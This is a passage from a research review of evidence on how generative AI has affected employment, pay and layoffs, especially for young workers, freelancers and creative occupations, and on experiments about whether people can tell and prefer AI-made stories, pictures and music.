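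Their case depends most on interest rates. Frank and colleagues found a large and highly significant effect that they would have attributed to ChatGPT, but it almost vanished when they included the Federal Reserve's main rate in their model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared occupations by how strongly past changes in interest rates had affected them. The table gives their estimates of how far employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, between November 2022 and June 2026. The estimates use data from firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

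| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for interest rates | Adjusted for remote work | Adjusted for share of college graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −15.2 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −6.2 | −6.6 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.9 |

None of the estimates for workers over 25 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For the youngest group, adjusting for interest rates does not change the result. That check is not decisive, because the measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make and build things, as the Stanford researchers acknowledge. It may be a poor guide to how higher rates affected software firms in 2022.

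The method that Frank and colleagues used has the opposite problem. Interest rates rose only once in this period, so anything else that changed over the same months would look like an effect of rates. Since then, rates have levelled off and come down, while the gap among young workers in the payroll data has kept widening. If rates were the main cause, the gap should have started to close by now.

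The over-hiring explanation is easier to check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped all computer occupations and, separately, all technology firms, and got nearly the same result, which also counts against the tax change as an explanation. They also extended the comparison back to 2018. Relative to other jobs, exposed jobs for young people grew about 13 points up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. A correction should have ended by November 2022, when they were back to roughly their pre-pandemic level, but they have lost about 17 more points since then.

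College education is the hardest of these explanations to dismiss. The estimate for the youngest workers halves, to 9.1 points, when the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, and it is no longer significant at the 5% level. Graduates may have been doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or the jobs that AI can do may tend to be those held by graduates, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, exposed jobs that mostly don't need a degree have also declined, which supports the AI explanation.

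Frank and colleagues think the education result supports their view, since it suggests a weak market for new graduates generally. They also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that job advertisements for junior and senior staff in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. This is hard to reconcile with an effect concentrated on beginners, although firms don't advertise every post they fill and sometimes advertise posts they never fill.

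Both sides agree that the release of ChatGPT is a poor starting date. Language models were improving before it and have improved much faster since, so a sudden break in late 2022 was unlikely. This weakens any study that attributes every change since then to AI, as well as the argument that AI isn't responsible because nothing changed suddenly that month. The early trouble in 2022 probably had other causes, but those causes don't easily explain a gap that has kept growing into 2026.

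### Workplaces that use AI and workplaces that don't

Comparisons of exposed and unexposed occupations don't show whether the workers in them use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly and matched their answers to monthly tax records. The survey, sent through Statistics Denmark to people's official digital mailboxes in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, office clerks, marketing professionals and journalists.

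Chatbots had spread widely. Where employers encouraged their use and supplied both tools and training, 93% of workers had tried them. Yet workers who used chatbots did no better or worse in earnings or hours than similar workers who didn't, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found no significant effects in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used a chatbot every day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks.

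Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use as at those that did. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the trouble young workers have had, at least up to December 2024, when the records end. Denmark has low costs of hiring and firing, so employment law is unlikely to be hiding an effect.

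The comparison could still miss harm that falls on a whole trade. If companies that use AI can sell copywriting for less, agencies without it may lose orders and stop hiring too, so both groups shrink and the comparison shows no difference. Revelio Labs points out in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that firms may also hold back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers who saw evidence of how much white-collar work AI can automate changed their beliefs but not their hiring plans, which counts somewhat against the idea that expectations are holding back hiring.

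In contrast to the Danish study, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) compared American firms that advertised jobs for people to work on generative AI with firms that did not, and found that junior employment fell at the first group from 2023. A firm that creates such a post is probably more committed to AI than one that lets its staff use a chatbot, and may also be reorganising in other ways. Frank and colleagues note that junior employment in the same data had already begun to fall behind senior employment in mid-2022.

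### The graduates of 2026

AI agents have improved a great deal since the Danish records ended, so the newest figures matter more than usual. In early 2026 Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. For people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Using the same months matters because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year.

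They found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Official unemployment statistics leave out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Counting them raised the graduate unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do from home, which fits the remote-work explanation better than the AI one.

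The survey includes few people in this narrow age group, so it could miss a moderate rise, and an average over all graduates can hide a bad year for some. To look for such differences, *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measured how exposed each college major was, based on the occupations its graduates had usually entered. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed new graduates, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors.

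Someone who studied computing and now works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate misses that kind of loss. Other data suggest that such losses aren't yet common. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years but is still lower than in 2017. The institute doesn't think exposure to AI is driving the weakness in the graduate market.

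### Pay

Employers could also respond to AI by paying less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries by age or exposure, but their records exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up much of the pay in some highly exposed jobs. In Denmark, 98% of chatbot users reported no effect on their earnings, according to the summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Pay grew 12 points faster for the minority who had moved to a new occupation than for other workers, but people often earn more when they change jobs, with or without AI.

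The most pessimistic estimate comes from the investment company Apollo. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It finds a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations where people use Claude most, and no effect on employment. The wording doesn't make clear whether pay is 6.7% lower or growing slightly more slowly. The larger loss is more likely, because the paper estimates a total loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

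The Apollo study's finding that service workers lost 24.3% of their pay is hard to believe, since a drop of that size should be obvious in any payroll data. It would also be strange for AI to cut pay by so much without reducing employment at all. The study still raises the possibility, which the other studies treat as secondary, that workers keep their jobs but lose bargaining power.

Frank and colleagues report a milder change for graduates. Before ChatGPT, first jobs more exposed to AI paid slightly more than others, after accounting for the graduates' degrees and universities. That premium has since shrunk by about 70%. The salaries are a company's estimates from job titles and other details, so part of the change may come from the estimation method.

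### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Newspapers report announced layoffs more often than any of these comparisons. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy with roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

A company's explanation for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. Executives who hired too many people or whose sales have fallen may find it more flattering to tell investors that they are adopting AI, a practice critics call "AI washing". Other companies cut staff to help pay for data centres and software. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts layoff announcements, said in April 2026 that the money for the jobs may be going to AI whether or not AI is doing the work.

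The monthly figures also change too sharply for AI's abilities to explain. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts that month, but only 1,265 five months later, in October. A few large announcements, or a change in what investors like to hear, could produce such a swing. The May record is also in doubt, because MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) gave a figure of about 50,000 for October 2025. Both numbers can be right only if they count different things.

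Layoff announcements can also understate the effect. They leave out jobs that managers decide not to advertise and teams that shrink as people retire. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that firms are mainly hiring fewer young people, most of the effect would not show up in layoff counts. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026, about twice the average rate of announced layoffs. The model compares industries with more and less AI, so it shares the weaknesses of the other exposure studies.

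### Large losses within a steady total

A severe loss of jobs in one small group can leave total national employment almost unchanged. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the employees in the ADP sample, and 57% of them had exposed jobs in November 2022, so young people in exposed jobs were under 6% of the workforce. If their numbers had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment, which grew by 6% over the same period, would be about 1% higher. The loss is hard to see even within the age group, whose total employment fell by only 2%, because young people found more work in less exposed occupations.

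Growth elsewhere can also hide job losses, because national figures combine gains and losses even when they fall on different people. Goldman estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a marketing assistant in New York can't easily take one in Louisiana.

Goldman sees job losses concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology work. In August 2026 its researchers described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By October the bank was warning that the effects had reached finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

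Customer service is the clearest example of a whole occupation in decline. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by Revelio Labs in October 2026, reports that worldwide employment in call centres is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The fall began in rich countries, but moving work abroad cannot fully explain it, because that would have left the worldwide total about the same. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

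In the ADP data, employment of the youngest American customer service representatives fell after ChatGPT's release, while employment of older representatives held steady or grew, according to a chart from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

Experience protects workers less once they have lost a job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest among those laid off because of AI, and that finding new work takes about five weeks longer. Older workers look safe in employment totals because most have kept their jobs, and too few have lost them to change the average.

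## What has happened to paid creative work

Goldman Sachs's economists list graphic design among the few fields where they see AI eliminating jobs. But payroll records are a poor guide to most creative work, because many illustrators, writers and musicians work for themselves. Much of the evidence about them comes from online marketplaces, which record every job offer, sale and upload.

### The size of the creative workforce

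Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations had 2,046,290 employees in the United States in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Office occupations had nearly nine times as many, and sales occupations more than six times as many.

| Occupations | Employees, May 2025 | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 17,753,430 | 11.4% |
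| – customer service representatives | 2,595,750 | 1.7% |
| Sales | 13,424,300 | 8.6% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2,046,290 | 1.3% |
| – graphic designers | 197,830 | 0.13% |
| – writers and authors | 47,940 | 0.03% |
| – painters, sculptors and illustrators | 11,220 | 0.01% |

The official arts group is broader than most people's idea of creative work. It includes about 280,000 athletes, coaches and referees and 165,000 people who arrange shop displays. Without them, the group shrinks to 1.6 million.

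The tables also leave out the self-employed, which matters more here than in most trades. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) compares employee counts for nine creative occupations with the government's employment projections, which include the self-employed. The projections put the number of art directors at 135,000 in 2024, compared with 53,070 employees in 2025, and the number of fine artists at 26,500, compared with 11,220. Across all nine occupations the broader count is 47% higher, although the two programmes also define some occupations differently. Even if the arts group had one self-employed worker for every employee, it would still make up less than 3% of American workers.

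If AI eliminated one in fifteen office and sales jobs, about as many people would be out of work as if it eliminated every job in the arts group. So if the main worry is how many people lose their livelihoods, creative work can be only a small part of it. Counting workers is much less useful for judging the worry about meaning, because employment tables don't record who writes poems in the evening or who reads them. Many people also do some creative work in other occupations, such as marketing managers who write slogans.

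### Freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms should show the effects of AI sooner than payrolls, because a client who starts using a chatbot can stop ordering product descriptions the same day without laying anyone off. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied Upwork, a large marketplace where freelancers bid for short projects. They treated the 2022 releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and then of ChatGPT, as natural experiments. They compared freelancers whose work a tool could do with those in fields where they expected little effect. For ChatGPT, for instance, they compared copyeditors and proofreaders with people in fields such as video editing.

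Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in the affected text occupations won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less on the platform after ChatGPT's release. Since earnings fell by more than contracts, the average contract probably paid about 3% less. Image generators had an effect of the same size on freelancers who worked with pictures. The data cover only six to eight months after each release, and the losses were still growing at the end of that period.

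Within each occupation, the freelancers with the best records lost the most. The researchers suggest that weaker freelancers could now produce work nearly as good as the best, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for a reputation. American payroll records show the opposite pattern among employees, whom experience seems to have protected. But senior employees know their firm and its customers, while a freelancer's reputation mostly helps new clients judge whether the work will be good.

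*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024) found much larger effects. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job posts on a leading global platform for writing and coding, which they judged prone to automation, with posts for jobs that need more manual skill. Posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to the others within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image-making fell by 17% after the image generators arrived. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, the fall was 30% for writing alone, 21% for software and web development, and 10% for engineering.

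A 21% fall in job posts and a 2% fall in contracts per working freelancer may reflect much the same event, because the average leaves out the losses of freelancers who quit. Suppose 100 writers share 200 contracts a month, or two each. If contracts drop by 21% to 158 and 19 writers give up, the remaining 81 have 1.95 contracts each, only 2.5% fewer than before. There is some evidence that this has happened. The same review describes research in which the number of writing and translation jobs and the number of active freelancers both shrank, with jobs shrinking faster.

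The early evidence is weaker for pictures than for text. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), another study of this kind, found that demand for writing and programming work fell after ChatGPT's release. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper about freelancers in Kenya, reports that the 2023 study found no such fall for image work, and suggests that the image tools of the time were still too narrow. All these studies concern small projects with a clear end product. Hui, Reshef and Zhou acknowledge that such work is probably easier to hand to AI than an ordinary job, so their percentages are a poor forecast for staff designers or editors.

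### Freelance demand in 2025 and 2026

Three years later, clients order much less writing, but demand for video has held up well. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job posts on Upwork with a sample of more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall. The decline has continued since. The table gives each field's share of all Upwork posts, with the 2025 shares calculated from the changes the paper reports.

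| Field | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Relative change | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% | 14.45% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% | 10.18% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% | 0.15% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% | 5.91% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% | 2.30% |
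| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% | 1.02% |

Writing lost the most share, and it is also what people most often do with ChatGPT. Art and illustration lost about a tenth of its share in one year, which fits the idea that image programs have caught up since the early studies. Web and mobile design shrank as fast as illustration even though almost nobody does it in ChatGPT, which is hard to explain as simple replacement. Clients may be using specialised software for it, or may need fewer new websites. Of the 63 fields that the researchers could match, 43 followed the expected pattern, in which fields that people often handle with ChatGPT lost share and the others gained it.

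These figures are shares, so they don't measure how much freelancers earn. The same researchers also looked at pay for posts that involve AI, such as those asking for AI-generated video or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed budgets for these projects were 52% higher than for other work in the same field and month, but hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, so the jobs were bigger but paid about the same per hour. Larger projects may suit a video editor who can add AI tools to a wider service, but they do little for a blog writer whose clients have stopped posting. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both gain if the public sees AI as reorganising freelance work more than destroying it, though the fall in writing posts doesn't flatter either company.

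### Stock images made by people and by AI

Stock image sites sell pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists who need, for example, a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article on petrol prices. These buyers seldom care who made the picture, so AI work can compete directly with human work. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest of these sites, which began letting artists sell AI-generated pictures in December 2022 if they labelled them. For legal reasons, the site kept AI pictures out of some markets, including those for images that contain brand names, and Goldberg and Lam used these markets as the comparison group.

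The site also charges the same price for every picture and pays the artist a fixed 33% of it. Human artists therefore couldn't cut their prices to meet the new competition, and any fall in their sales would reduce their income roughly in proportion.

In the latest estimates, from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), total sales rose by 82% and the number of active artists by 47%, but sales of pictures made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of artists selling them fell by 29%. If the site would otherwise have sold 100 pictures, it now sold 182, of which about 72 were made without AI and 110 with it. About a quarter of the AI pictures replaced human-made ones, and the rest were extra sales. That is good for buyers and for the site, but artists working without AI sold fewer pictures even though the market grew.

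The estimates have changed a good deal between versions. A year earlier, Goldberg and Lam put the rise in total sales at 39% and the loss of artists working without AI at 23%. Both versions found changes in the same direction, but the size of those changes is uncertain. Some of the artists counted as lost may have kept selling on the site using AI tools, in which case they lost their old way of working but still had an income.

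The harm was uneven. AI took over the markets for niche subjects almost completely. Human artists kept more of the market for pictures of people, perhaps because a picture showing someone's likeness needs that person's signed permission, which is harder to supply for an AI-generated face. This legal rule seems to have protected photographers more than their skill did. The result also matters in the lawsuits over AI training, because American courts consider the effect on the market for the original work when deciding whether copying it was fair use.

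### Work that people follow for its author

Work that people choose for its maker, as readers choose a novelist and collectors choose a painter, should be safer from AI than stock pictures. The Japanese site Pixiv allows a partial test, because artists who post anime and manga art there build an audience and then earn money from subscriptions and private commissions. On 3 October 2022 the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated. The share was 4% for new comics, because the generator could not yet keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

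*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses the comic artists as a comparison group for the illustrators. Illustrators who did not use AI posted 10.1% less work after the release. The fall was 14.3% among those who linked to commercial pages, such as subscription sites, and disproportionately large among the 1% who posted the most. Each illustration also drew fewer bookmarks. Among artists who mainly drew characters from one franchise, such as Pokémon, both posts and bookmarks fell further where AI users had posted more pictures of the same characters.

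The franchise result helps explain why a following gave these artists only limited protection. Many visitors were probably looking for Pokémon more than for a particular artist, so another picture of the same character would do. The illustrators most exposed to this competition began to draw characters from more franchises and avoid the tags that AI users favoured. An artist's protection seems to depend less on whether a work has a known author than on whether the audience would accept someone else's work instead.

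Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found a bigger fall on the American art site DeviantArt, where the number of works digital artists published fell by 21% relative to artists who make crafts by hand. But in November 2022 DeviantArt launched its own image generator and began including members' art in AI training data by default. Some artists may have stopped posting in protest, or to keep their work out of the data, while drawing as much as before. Kim and colleagues add that earlier research looked mostly at prolific and popular artists, who react most strongly, so it may exaggerate the effect on everyone else.

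Neither study measured income, but for the worry about meaning, lost bookmarks may matter as much as lost income. Most people who post on such sites will never make a living from their art, and attention from strangers is a large part of what they get in return. The Pixiv result is some of the best evidence so far that AI can reduce admiration for creators, including unpaid amateurs.

### Employment and pay in the official figures

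Official counts show that the number of employed graphic designers fell clearly, while the number of employed writers barely changed. Adobe reports that employed graphic designers fell 7.7%, from 214,260 in May 2024 to 197,830 in May 2025. The whole arts group shrank by 2.5%, from 2,098,690 employees in 2024 according to *Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media Occupations*, an unofficial copy of the government's figures. Graphic designers make up a tenth of the group but account for nearly a third of the loss.

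The median wage of graphic designers rose by 2.7% in the same year, about as fast as prices. Steady pay alongside fewer jobs does not mean the remaining designers are doing well. If firms mainly stopped hiring beginners, as payroll records suggest for occupations exposed to AI in general, the median would rise even if nobody got a raise.

There were about 47,800 employed writers and authors in May 2024, according to *Writers and Authors salary*, another unofficial copy, and 47,940 a year later. Their median hourly pay rose by 6%, although the average barely moved. These figures leave out freelancers, so they are compatible with the collapse in freelance content writing. Staff writers also do much more than draft text, and a company that once bought blog posts from a freelancer may now have an employee produce them with a chatbot.

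The figures also change slowly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of survey responses for each edition. The May 2025 tables still include answers from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. A drop of 7.7% in a single year is large for a series this smooth, even if part of it is chance. It also casts doubt on the government's projection that the number of graphic designers will grow by 2.1% between 2024 and 2034.

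Over the longer term, pay has risen in some creative occupations and fallen in others. After inflation, the median wage of fine artists fell by 12.1% between 2015 and 2025 and that of film and video editors by 10.1%, while that of special effects artists and animators rose by 17.4%. AI cannot explain most of this. Art directors' real pay, for instance, had already fallen by 2016. Fine artists' real pay peaked around 2021 and then fell sharply, which fits the timing of the image generators, but inflation was also high in that period, and so few fine artists are employees that a single year's figure can swing widely. Adobe, which sells AI image tools to these professions, compiled the numbers from government data.

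In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis (2026) tested whether AI had affected artists' earnings, using national data from 2017 to 2024 that included self-employed artists. He compared artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to language models, based on the 2023 exposure labels from Eloundou and colleagues, and found no clear fall in earnings. The employment results varied with the method he used, and some pointed to slower growth in the more exposed occupations. Working hours responded more clearly than pay did, which he thinks could mean that artists now go through more drafts and revisions without earning more.

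Makridis's research is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024, but it could miss two kinds of harm. His exposure scores may misstate how exposed illustrators are, because the 2023 raters did not count making pictures as something language models could do directly. He also compared artists with other artists, so a loss that affected all of them equally would not show up.

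### What creators report

In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 23% of freelance creatives had already gained economically from AI, and 17% already felt insecure because of it. The two shares were closer than in any other group Anthropic describes. Freelance creatives were about four times as likely as interviewees overall to have experienced economic displacement. Among entrepreneurs, small business owners and people with side projects, 47% reported a real benefit, about twice the share among freelance creatives.

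The 17% probably understates insecurity among freelance creatives as a whole, because an illustrator who refuses to touch AI or a copywriter who has left the trade is unlikely to be among Claude's users. The size of the effect on income is also unknown, because the interviews recorded whether people described a gain or a loss, but not the amount.

Smaller interview studies better show how gain and insecurity go together. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Of those 11, ten used AI tools, seven said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for human freelancers, and six were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo used to take three to five days, that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. Eleven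 people are too few to represent the whole trade, but their answers fit what Chin and colleagues found on Upwork, where clients still buy design but increasingly expect AI to be part of it.

On Pixiv, by contrast, fewer than 0.5% of established artists adopted AI as a main tool. Part of the difference is timing, because the Pixiv data come from the first months of image generators. But the two groups also sell different things. A client who orders a logo wants it quickly and cheaply, and a designer who refuses to use AI may lose the order to one who does. Subscribers who pay for an artist's drawings may leave if they learn that AI made them, so the artist has a reason to keep drawing by hand.

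The same artist often does both commercial and personal work. The sociologists Petre and Ticona spent a year interviewing authors, screenwriters, voice actors and visual artists. Their paper, *The Starving Artist vs. A.I.*, points out that making a living from art has never been easy. Many artists have managed it by taking commercial jobs they cared about less. An illustrator who loses work on logos and stock pictures may therefore also lose the time for personal drawings, even if AI doesn't compete with those.

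## Experiments on making and judging creative work with AI

Illustrators who lose commissions to AI image programs may still hope that the public prefers human work. Experiments can test this better than sales figures can, because researchers control what people see and what they are told about its origin. Sales figures can't settle the question because AI pictures are also cheaper and quicker to get, and buyers often don't know who made what they buy. Other experiments have people make creative work and record how good it is, how much it resembles everyone else's and how the makers feel about it.

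### Telling AI's work from a person's

In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The human pictures were well-regarded works, and people who make AI art had submitted the AI ones, so both sets were strong examples. Image generators have improved since, so people would probably do worse today.

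Listeners have similar trouble with music. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), they did no better than chance at picking out the AI song when researchers paired it with a human song at random. They could tell the difference when the two songs were very similar, though people rarely hear music in such pairs. The similarity may have helped because a synthetic-sounding voice stands out more next to a real one singing much the same thing.

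Researchers at Villanova University ran the main recent test with fiction. They recruited 1,682 readers and used three stories by human authors and three that AI had generated from them, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers could not tell which stories came from AI.

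Computer programs are much better than people at identifying AI prose. Leading language models can do this about as well as specialised detectors, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by human authors and five AI models, all written from the same 10,272 prompts. Its classifier scored 93.9% on a standard measure of accuracy even after editing removed differences in style, because the AI models made similar choices about how to tell a story.

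Publishers can check for AI work that their readers would miss. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over signs that AI had generated about 78% of it. Human authors can't count on readers to notice an AI substitute, so they depend on publishers and shops to check for one.

### What people prefer when they don't know who made it

Readers who can't identify AI's work might still like it less. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and graduates of leading American writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers compared one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and judged which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 of the graduates, who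 never judged their own work, and 516 other people with a college education.

The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions as the human writers. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The figures in the last column come from the paper, and the others are converted from its odds ratios in the same way.

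| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author's works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper describes trained writers as having a six- to eightfold preference for human passages over those from AI given only instructions. Those figures are odds ratios, which make the preference sound larger than the shares do. The writers chose the human passage in a little under three pairs out of four. General readers agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance, so their preference for AI was an average over very different tastes.

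Fine-tuning removed the habits that had put trained readers off, such as clichés. A leading detector flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost was $81 per author, excluding the human work of turning raw text into a publishable novel. The 2026 tests of language models as detectors don't show that these models would catch prose from a model trained on a single author's books.

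This is some of the strongest experimental evidence for the fear that AI will replace creators, but the human writers were copying another author's voice in a short passage, which few novelists do for a living. The result is more worrying for the celebrated authors whose styles were copied, because a cheap program could produce text that readers accept as being in their style. The AI models dated from 2024, so newer ones may need less special training to win over expert readers.

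The Villanova readers also found the AI stories more engaging, according to CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026), though they valued a story more when they believed a person had written it. The AI had worked from human stories, so the result is better evidence that AI can retell a story engagingly than that it can invent one.

### What a label changes

Some Pew respondents predicted that they would like a painting less if AI had made it, and experiments have found this effect. In the research that Chen and colleagues review, people liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful and profound, when they were labeled as AI-made. The effect appeared even when participants said they couldn't tell AI works from human ones, and it was stronger among people who think creativity is uniquely human. In another experiment, people who had already rated an image lowered their rating after learning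 that AI had made it.

Labels also affect which music people choose. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 41% of listeners preferred the AI-made calm track when both tracks were correctly labeled. When the AI track was falsely credited to a human composer, 72% preferred it. The music was the same in both cases, but the study was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

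It is less clear whether audiences penalise AI work or favour human work. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners liked music labelled as AI-generated about as much as music with no label (average ratings of 2.87 and 2.89), but they liked music labelled as a soundtrack more (3.15). However, "soundtrack" suggests a professional film composer as well as a human one, so prestige may explain part of the higher rating.

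Most pictures and songs reach people without a reliable label, so people guess whether a person or AI made them. Chen and colleagues found that respondents believed a person had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other people who saw the same pictures believed this only 54.6% of the time. The link between favouring a picture and believing a person made it was as strong for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones, and it held for all 50 pictures.

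People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may infer from their enjoyment that a person made it. The picture test can't separate the two, because respondents named their favourite after making all their guesses. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human poet for each extra point they gave on a seven-point scale, although they rated the AI poems higher on average. Enjoyment therefore seems to shape the guess at least sometimes, and the guess may also shape enjoyment.

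Disliking AI art did little to keep people from choosing it. Among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% named an AI-made favourite, close to the 52% that random choice would produce. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. This suggests that people who care about human expression can end up admiring a machine's work as a person's. Artists replaced by AI can therefore lose admiration as well as income. Clear labels would return some of that admiration, so the value people place on human work protects artists best when audiences know who made what.

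### Better stories that are more alike

People who use AI as a helper tend to produce better work, but as a group their work becomes less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One randomly chosen group wrote unaided. A second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that AI had been available.

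Stories by people with access to one AI-generated idea scored 5.4% higher on novelty than unaided stories, and those by people with access to five scored 8.1% higher. On "usefulness", which covered how suitable and publishable a story was, the gains were 3.7% and 9.0%. Nearly all of the benefit went to people who had done poorly on a short test of verbal creativity, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. When the low scorers had access to five ideas, raters judged their stories up to 26.6% better written, which put them level with the most creative writers.

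Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, found a similar levelling. They had 360 participants, mostly economics students in Venice, write about 150 words on what they would create if they could do so by thought alone. Participants' scores on a creativity test predicted how well they did without AI but not with ChatGPT. This fits Hui, Reshef and Zhou's explanation for why freelancers with the best records lost most on Upwork.

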